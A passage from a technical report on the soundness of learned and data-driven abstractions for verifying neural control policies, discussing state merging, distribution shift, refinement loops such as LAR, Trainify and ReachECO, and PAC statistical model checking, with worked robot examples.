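Their theorem doesn't cover avoiding unsafe states. The robot's certificate proves that every run ends, including runs that end in a fall. The method also doesn't extend directly to the probability of reaching an unsafe state. The number of steps left drops by one with each step, which leaves a margin for small errors. The exact unsafety probability of a state equals the average over its next states, which leaves no margin, so errors can accumulate up to k × e. Adding a margin would mean certifying a deliberately higher risk.

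### Averages inside a merged state

Confidence intervals bound the error from having too few samples, but not the error from merging states. If we record 10,000 runs and merge n1 and n2 into N, the 95% interval for the probability of a fall from N is about 0.044 to 0.052. If the two states later become equally likely, the true probability is 0.16, far outside that interval. More data would only narrow the interval around the old average.

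Gracia and Lahijanian (2026) state in *On the Optimality of Uncertain MDP Abstractions* that soundness requires the set of permitted distributions for each abstract state and action to contain the true next-state distribution of every concrete state in that abstract state. For N under the robot's policy, the interval for the probability of falling must therefore run at least from 0.02 to 0.3. This interval also covers the coloured marks of the previous section, because whatever happened earlier in the run, the robot is in n1 or n2 with some probabilities, and its risk of falling is a weighted average of 0.02 and 0.3.

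Merging also distorts timing. Peper and colleagues note in their guide that a model with merged states doesn't distinguish a system that is about to leave a cell from one that has just entered. Suppose a robot always takes exactly ten steps to cross a cell and reach a ledge. In the counted chain, it leaves the cell with probability 0.1 at each step, so it reaches the ledge within five steps with probability 0.41, which the real robot never does. The chain also gives a probability of 0.12 that the robot is still in the cell after 20 steps, although the real robot reached the ledge after ten. The risk calculated for a requirement with a deadline can therefore be too high or too low, even if the average crossing time is right.

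Bounding the merging error from data requires an assumption about the states that the data missed. Gracia and Lahijanian (2025), in *Data-Driven Control via Conditional Mean Embeddings*, assume that if two states are at most η apart, their next-state distributions are at most L × η apart in Wasserstein distance, where L is a known constant. Their tool widens the permitted set of distributions by this amount and by a further margin for learning error. It also needs independent samples and a bounded region that contains every next state.

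Abstraction methods that compute a new policy pick one action for each abstract state, but a trained network's decisions can change in the middle of a cell. Suppose the robot goes slow in state n1 and fast in state n2, on the other side of such a boundary. However close the two states are, the combined behaviour of policy and environment jumps between them, so no Lipschitz constant L exists. A verifier could apply the Lipschitz assumption to each action separately and then allow every action that the network might choose in the cell. But finding those actions requires either the network's weights or samples that happen to fall on both sides of the boundary.

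Smaller cells reduce the merging error but leave fewer samples in each. Gracia and Lahijanian (2026) note that even for a fully known system, smaller cells don't always tighten the bounds from an interval MDP. They prove convergence for a richer type of model, the set-valued MDP.

### When conditions change

Every bound so far assumes that the system keeps behaving as it did when the data were collected. Plambeck, Salamati and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Probabilistic Evaluation of Logic Properties with PAC-Confidence on Mealy Machines*, show how much a result can depend on such an assumption. Their model of a coffee machine is safe for 272 of the 1,024 possible sequences of five inputs. They report a safety probability of 0.27, which is correct for someone who picks inputs at random but is not a reliable estimate for someone who knows how to use the machine.

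Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, measure whether a learned model still fits a new environment. They study systems in which a neural network estimates the state from an image and a controller acts on the estimate. The controller and the dynamics are known, but the distribution of the estimation errors has to come from data. Their method keeps three probabilities separate:

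- α is the probability that the data were misleading, so that the intervals don't contain the true probabilities.
- β is the highest probability of failure that the interval MDP allows.
- γ is the probability that a new environment lies outside the intervals.

For the original environment, the guarantee is that, with confidence 1 − α, a run is safe with probability at least 1 − β. For a new environment, the confidence is 1 − γ instead. To compute 1 − γ, the method starts from a uniform prior over the error probabilities in each state and updates it with data from the new environment. It then draws many sets of probabilities from the posterior and counts how many lie within the original environment's intervals.

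For our robot, the old interval for the probability of entering n2 has an upper end of 0.125. If ten of 20 new runs pass through n2, the updated distribution puts about 0.00001 of its weight below 0.125. Validation would therefore detect the change long before anyone could estimate the new fall rate accurately.

In their main test, an agent has to reach a waypoint whose position it estimates with noise. The method guaranteed a success probability of at least 0.69 from the far corner. The team then added a constant bias to the estimates.

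| Bias | Success rate | Confidence that the model still fits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (four tests) | 1.000 | 0.65 to 0.78 |
| 2.45 | 0.505 | 0 |
| 2.60 | 0.263 | 0 |
| 3.00 | 0.025 | 0 |

The separation is perfect, but the shifts are large. The agent succeeds if it comes within 2 units of the waypoint, so a bias of 2.45 sends it towards a point outside the success zone. Peper and colleagues left out smaller biases because they couldn't establish whether those environments lay outside the model. An operator would most need such a test for small shifts that raise the risk gradually.

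The stated confidence in the intervals is also too high. The published algorithm divides α among the possible estimates within one state but not among the states. With α = 0.05 and 576 states, an average of up to 29 states could have a wrong interval. An estimate that never occurred in a state gets no interval, so the model can also lack transitions.

Validation has a similar weakness because the method computes a confidence for each state and reports the median. It uses the median because states with little new data would lower the minimum. Suppose only n2 becomes icy in the new environment. The robot moves from three states, whose confidences might be 0.9 at the start, 0.9 in n1 and 0 in n2. The median is 0.9, although the model no longer fits n2, the one dangerous state.

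Even the minimum would be too optimistic, because the guarantee holds only if all the relevant states fit. The method treats the states as independent, so the probability that they all fit is the product of their confidences. If only 20 states mattered and each had a confidence of 0.78, that probability would be 0.7%.

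## Can refinement repair a learned abstraction?

More data can reduce most of these errors, but someone has to decide where to collect it and which abstract states to split. Counterexample-guided refinement automates such decisions for derived abstractions, so several groups have adapted it to learned models. However, a learned model can be wrong in two ways, and refinement corrects only one.

### Refinement needs an alarm

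CEGAR refines a model only when the model checker reports a violation. This is enough for a derived abstraction, because its only possible errors are false alarms, and every false alarm comes with a counterexample that shows which abstract state to split. A learned abstraction can also omit a real violation. The check then passes without a counterexample, so the loop stops with the verdict "safe".

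Our robot's 20 recorded runs have a 37% chance of containing no fall. If they contain none, the chain estimated from their counts meets any limit on the probability of falling, so the refinement loop ends in its first round.

*An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) studies the same failure in programs that predict what an environment will do next. A language model writes the program from sampled transitions, and an acceptance test checks that the program reproduces them. If a critical event is missing from all the sampled runs, no score computed on the sampled inputs can distinguish a program that omits the event from a correct one.

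In one test environment, a cart can hit a wall. Whenever the sample contained no collisions, the learned program ignored the wall and passed the test. A planner using such a program drove the cart into the wall and got stuck there in every episode. Only 1.9% of the planner's queries fell in the region where the test was provably informative. Training a policy inside a learned model carries the same risk, because training favours behaviour that the model wrongly predicts to be safe and rewarding.

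### Testing alarms on fresh runs

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2016), in *Automatically 'Verifying' Discrete-Time Complex Systems through Learning, Abstraction and Refinement*, built the loop for systems that have logs but no model. Their method, LAR, takes a set of recorded runs and a limit r on the probability of reaching a bad state:

1. Start with only the predicates that appear in the property, and turn each recorded state into a list of true and false values.
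2. Learn a Markov chain from these abstract runs with a version of Alergia, the algorithm that *ATLAS* also uses.
3. Check the chain with PRISM. If it meets the limit, report "verified" and give the user the chain.
4. Otherwise, take a smallest set of bad paths whose total probability in the chain exceeds r. Sample fresh runs of the real system and count how many follow one of these paths.
5. If the fresh runs support a total above r, report a violation.
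6. If they don't, compare each transition's probability in the chain with its frequency in all the runs collected so far. Select the transition whose probability is most inflated.
7. Separate the recorded states that took this transition from those that left the same abstract state another way. A support vector machine, which finds a linear boundary between two sets of points, supplies the new predicate. Return to step 1.

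Step 4 uses a sequential test, which decides after every run whether to stop. It compares two hypotheses, that the paths have a total probability of r + δ or of r − δ, where δ is a margin chosen in advance. If d of n fresh runs follow one of the paths, the test computes

(r + δ)^d × (1 − r − δ)^(n−d) / [(r − δ)^d × (1 − r + δ)^(n−d)].

With permitted error rates of 5%, the counterexample counts as real once this ratio reaches 19 and as spurious once it falls to 1/19. If the limit is 0.1 and the margin is 0.05, 27 runs are enough to dismiss the counterexample, provided they all avoid the paths.

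The paper's running example is Crowds, a protocol that hides who sent a message by passing it among users. The requirement is that an eavesdropper observes the real sender more than once with probability at most 0.2. The first chain has two states, "at most once" and "more than once", and moves from the first to the second with probability 0.002 at each step. It has no state for the end of the protocol, so it eventually makes this move with probability 1.

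The fresh runs show that the alarm is false. The transition that stays in "at most once" is the most inflated. The support vector machine finds a predicate that separates the protocol's last round from the earlier ones. The new chain meets the limit and has a final state after which no further observation can happen.

### What "verified" meant in the experiments

LAR returned "verified" for all 13 configurations of four systems, including a simulated water-treatment plant whose tank must not run too low. Two learning methods without refinement failed on about half of them. The last column of the table shows the result when Wang and colleagues learned a chain with the same predicates from at least five times as much data. The "true" values for the plant are estimates from long simulations.

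| System | True probability | Limit | LAR's chain | Chain from more data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowds, size 5 | 0.146 | 0.175 | 0.155 | 0.156 |
| Crowds, size 15 | 0.092 | 0.111 | 0.066 | 0.082 |
| Water plant, setting 1 | 0.171 | 0.206 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| Water plant, setting 2 | 0.139 | 0.167 | 0.141 | 0.189 |
| Water plant, setting 3 | 0.333 | 0.400 | 0.227 | 0.300 |

The chains are small, with six states replacing about 8,000 in the first Crowds setting. But the team always set the limit at least 20% above the true probability, so every system met its requirement and a "verified" result could not be wrong. The experiments therefore don't test whether LAR misses violations.

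Eight of the 15 probabilities computed from LAR's chains are below the true value, so a chain may meet a safety limit that the plant itself violates. With a limit of 0.3, this would happen in the plant's third setting. In the second setting, the probability from the chain built with more data exceeds the limit, so the plant would be "verified" only with the smaller sample.

An earlier round may catch a violation that the final chain misses, because the fresh runs come from the real system, but only if there is an alarm in that round. In every experiment the first chain gave a probability of 1, so there was always at least one alarm. If a log contains no bad state, as with the robot's 20 clean runs, the first chain gives 0 and LAR never samples a fresh run.

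Wang and colleagues prove that a "verified" result is correct if the number of recorded runs is unlimited. With a finite number, they present the chain as something for experts to check. Their guarantee for reported violations is also weaker than it seems, because the 5% error rate applies to each test separately. The longest experiment took 20 rounds, so LAR had to dismiss 19 counterexamples. If each had an independent 5% chance of being wrongly accepted as real, the chance of at least one false report would be 62%.

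### The cost of ruling out a rare path

The sequential test is quick when the limit is 0.1, but a smaller limit needs a smaller margin and more runs. For a limit of 0.001 and a margin of 0.0005, dismissing a counterexample takes at least 2,900 runs.

Testing for a single rare path takes more runs. By the 3/n rule from the previous section, it takes about 30,000 runs in which the path never occurs to conclude with 95% confidence that its probability is at most 0.0001, and even then the path may be possible. The exact CEGAR loop can use solver queries to prove that the path is impossible, and these queries are no harder when the path is rare.

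If none of those 30,000 runs reaches any unsafe state, we can also conclude, with the same confidence and without a finite model, that the total probability of reaching one is at most 0.0001. For rare dangers, then, testing one counterexample by sampling can take as much work as answering the original question directly. Wang and colleagues mention direct statistical testing as an alternative to LAR and say it is hard to predict which will be faster.

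The test needs fewer samples if a simulator can start in any state. Suppose the path consists of two moves with probability 0.01 each. If about 300 samples started from the state between them don't include the second move, we can conclude that its probability is at most 0.01. With logs of a real system, we can't choose the starting state.

### Training the policy on the abstract states

LAR changes only the model, whereas *Trainify* (Jin, Tian and colleagues, 2022) also changes the policy. Trainify divides the state space into boxes, and the network takes the lower and upper limits of the current box as input instead of the exact state. All states in a box therefore get the same action, so no decision boundary can run through it.

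To check the policy, Trainify runs the network once per box. It uses the environment's known equations to compute a range that should contain every possible next state, and adds a transition to each box that this range overlaps. If the model checker finds a violation, Trainify halves the boxes involved along the variables that appear in the property, continues training on the finer boxes and checks again.

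Jin and colleagues' method responds to a counterexample by splitting abstract states and retraining the policy, without testing whether the counterexample is spurious. They say such a test is difficult because the abstraction hides which concrete start state the path came from. A false alarm therefore causes an unnecessary split and more training. Training also continues after a real violation, and the loop ends only when the new policy passes.

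The result is what this report calls a derived abstraction, and the policy fits it by construction. The loop takes nothing about the environment from data, so it doesn't have LAR's blind spot. But it needs known, deterministic dynamics, and the operator has to deploy the network together with the boxes, just as Bak and Tran's aircraft system has to be deployed with its rounding step.

The guarantee also depends on the computed ranges being correct. Trainify finds them with SciPy, a general numerical library, and a numerical optimiser can stop at a value that isn't the true maximum. In the paper's worked example, a car has position p between 0 and 0.2 and velocity v between 0 and 0.02, and its next velocity is v + 0.001 − 0.0025 × cos(3p). The paper gives 0.0165 as the upper limit for the next velocity, but a car with p = 0.2 and v = 0.02 reaches about 0.0189. This may be only a slip in the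 write-up. If the tool made the same error, it would leave out real transitions, and refinement couldn't restore them because nothing would show that they were missing.

Jin and colleagues tested 16 combinations of network and property across six standard control tasks. All 16 passed verification, and simulation found no violations. For conventionally trained networks, the existing tool Verisig 2.0 could prove 8 of the 16, and simulation found violations in three of the others. Average rewards were about the same for both kinds of training.

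Trainify's verification time hardly depends on the size of the network. On the car task, increasing the network from 16 to 200 neurons per layer raised this time from 27 to 29 seconds per round, while Verisig's time for the conventional networks rose from 46 to 3,709 seconds. The tasks have few variables, though, and for two of them the property covers only a fixed number of steps.

### Repairing single decisions

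Retraining a policy to fix one box can break another. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) avoid retraining in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*. Their method, ReachECO, also requires a policy with one action per cell and a sound over-approximation of the environment. When the analysis reaches an unsafe state, ReachECO looks for a different action in the preceding cell. If no action there can prevent the unsafe state, as when a car is already going too fast to brake in time, it goes back another step. Two repairs may require different actions in the same cell, so a solver then combines the changes.

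Kresse and colleagues prove that a controller that passes the check is safe for the number of steps checked, and for all time if the set of reachable states stops growing. The analysis also covers movement between decisions, so it detects a car crossing a wall between one decision and the next.

In a car-following task, ReachECO repaired all five trained controllers in about 19 seconds each. The team also trained other controllers for a further 200,000 steps with a method that rewards safety, but each still collided at least once in simulation.

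A controller for a simulated car had no unsafe run in 1,000, but this doesn't prove it safe, because the risk could still be 0.3%. The analysis found a possible violation after three steps. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, and the repaired controller passed. Kresse and colleagues don't know whether the original danger was real or a false alarm. If the model is sound, this uncertainty is harmless, because at worst the repair changed a few actions unnecessarily.

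### Searching for failures after a pass

Trainify and ReachECO both require the environment's equations. Without them, the simplest response to a passed check is to keep looking for failures in the real system. Le and colleagues reported finding dozens of violations this way after Storm had found none. But a search that finds no failures doesn't prove the policy is safe, because the probability that it would find an existing failure is unknown.

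Fresh runs drawn from normal operation give a statistical guarantee. Aguilar Martín proves that when the acceptance sample is independent of the training sample, their probabilities of missing an event multiply. If we learn the robot's chain from 20 runs and test it on 20 new ones, the probability that neither set contains a fall is 0.952⁴⁰, or 14%, compared with 37% for the training runs alone.

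A targeted search for failures can show that a transition exists, but the model's probability for that transition has to come from ordinary runs. Suppose a search repeatedly starts the robot in n2 and records 50 falls. Adding these runs to the log would greatly exaggerate how often the robot enters n2.

Failures can also improve the policy directly. *Probabilistic Counterexample Guidance for Safer Reinforcement Learning (Extended Version)* (2023) builds small simulations around probabilistic counterexamples and trains the policy in them. Violations during later learning were 40.3% lower on average than with two standard algorithms. This training makes the policy safer in practice but doesn't bound the remaining risk.

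### Comparing the model with the system

A different remedy is to look for disagreements between the model and the system whether or not the model passes. L* does this with its equivalence queries. For a recurrent network these queries are only approximate, so they can find errors but can't show that there are none.

Jeppu, Melham and Kroening (2021), in *Active Learning of Abstract System Models from Traces using Model Checking [Extended]*, make the comparison exact for systems whose program code is available. They learn an automaton from recorded runs and derive a condition for each state, requiring its outgoing transitions to allow every step the program can take next. The program verifier CBMC tests these conditions on the code. If one fails, CBMC returns the missing step, a new run containing it is added to the recorded runs, and the learner builds a new automaton.

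For our robot, an automaton learned from 20 runs without a fall would allow only "goal" after "edge". If the simulator's code has a branch where the robot falls, CBMC would find it at once, however rarely the simulator takes it and even if no property has failed.

CBMC may return a step from a state that the program never reaches. The method then tries to prove the state unreachable, and treats the step as real if it can't. The automaton may therefore allow behavior that the program can't produce, but once all the conditions hold, it allows everything the program can do, which restores soundness for yes/no safety. Jeppu and colleagues applied the method to code generated from 28 example control models.

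A neural policy poses two obstacles. The code has to include the network, and CBMC reached correct verdicts in fewer than half of the neural-network runs described earlier. The automaton also has no probabilities, so someone still has to estimate them and allow for error in the estimates.

*Bisimulation Learning* (2024) trains a classifier on sampled states and transitions to group states that behave alike. A solver checks the grouping over the whole state space and, if it finds a transition that breaks the grouping, returns that transition as new training data. In a bisimulation, every abstract counterexample corresponds to a real one, so a finished model raises no false alarms. *Branching Bisimulation Learning* (2025) extends the method from deterministic systems to systems with several possible next states.

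*Existence and Synthesis of Multi-Resolution Approximate Bisimulations for Continuous-State Dynamical Systems* (2025) adds a second loop. The method uses counterexamples to retrain the relation between real and abstract states, and if it finds no suitable relation, it divides the state space more finely.

These methods do complete the refinement loop, because the solver searches for errors in the model directly, without first needing a safety violation. They learn a candidate abstraction from data and then prove it correct, so the final model is a derived abstraction. Like any derived abstraction, it requires a description of the system that a solver can analyse.

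### Treating the unknown as unsafe

If only samples are available, one can at least add an "unknown" state to the model, send it all the probability that the data don't account for, and count it as unsafe.

Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger (2019), in *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games*, compute an upper bound in this way. For each recorded transition from s to t, let L(s, t) be a lower confidence limit on its probability, and let U(t) be the upper bound on the risk from t. With the policy fixed,

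U(s) = the sum, over all recorded next states t, of L(s, t) × U(t), plus (1 − the sum of all L(s, t)).

The second part is the unknown probability, multiplied by the worst possible risk, 1.

Suppose the robot reached the goal from the edge in all 20 recorded runs. Ashok and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, which gives a lower bound of 1 − √(ln 20 / 40) ≈ 0.73 on the probability of reaching the goal, with 95% confidence. They assign the remaining 0.27 to "unknown", so the upper bound on the risk from the edge is 0.27, while the plain counted chain gives a risk of 0. With 1,000 runs and 48 falls, the upper bound is 0.087.

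The policy now fails a limit of 0.1 after 20 runs and passes after 1,000. The "unknown" state turns a possible missed violation into an alarm. The counterexample goes through "unknown", which shows where there are too few samples, and refinement means collecting more there. Ashok and colleagues do this iteratively for MDPs, using the current bounds to choose which actions to simulate next.

Repeating the check makes a wrong answer more likely. A 95% confidence interval is wrong 5% of the time, and someone who keeps collecting data until the answer looks good has many chances to stop at a wrong one. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, found this mistake in most published methods of this type and say that it invalidates the methods' correctness proofs. Ashok and colleagues avoid it by assigning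 half of the total allowed error probability to the first round, a quarter to the second, and so on.

Kueffner and colleagues instead use confidence sequences, which are intervals that hold for every sample size at once, so the user can check after any number of samples and decide whether to stop. Their tool needed about 50 times fewer samples on average than the previous state of the art. It assumes the possible transitions are known, or that a first phase has found them using a minimum probability p_min.

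Without such knowledge, the "unknown" state helps little on long runs. For the patrolling robot of the previous section, an unknown probability of 0.001 per step gives a bound of 0.181 over 200 steps, and a bound of 1 if there is no deadline. A known p_min eventually removes the unknown transition, but for p_min = 0.0001 this again takes about 30,000 samples from one state.

Ashok and colleagues measured how much this knowledge helps on 16 benchmarks, with 30 minutes for each. Given the number of successors of each action, the tool produced a final interval less than 0.1 wide on all 16. Given only p_min, it did so on six and learned nothing on five.

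Offline reinforcement learning, which trains policies from fixed data sets, uses a similar construction. *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism* (2021) sends every state and action that the data don't cover to an extra state with no reward. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends a simulated run when it enters a region marked as unreliable. Marking uncovered actions isn't enough for safety, because the data can also miss outcomes of recorded actions. In the robot's 20 clean runs, going slow in n1 is a recorded action, so such a model would count it as covered and still omit the fall. The confidence limits of Ashok and colleagues also cover these missing outcomes.

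The resulting guarantee is statistical, and it doesn't account for averaging within merged states. If n1 and n2 are merged into N, more runs only bring the bound closer to the average risk of 0.048. The model's risk then stays below the 0.1 limit, so no alarm triggers a split of N.
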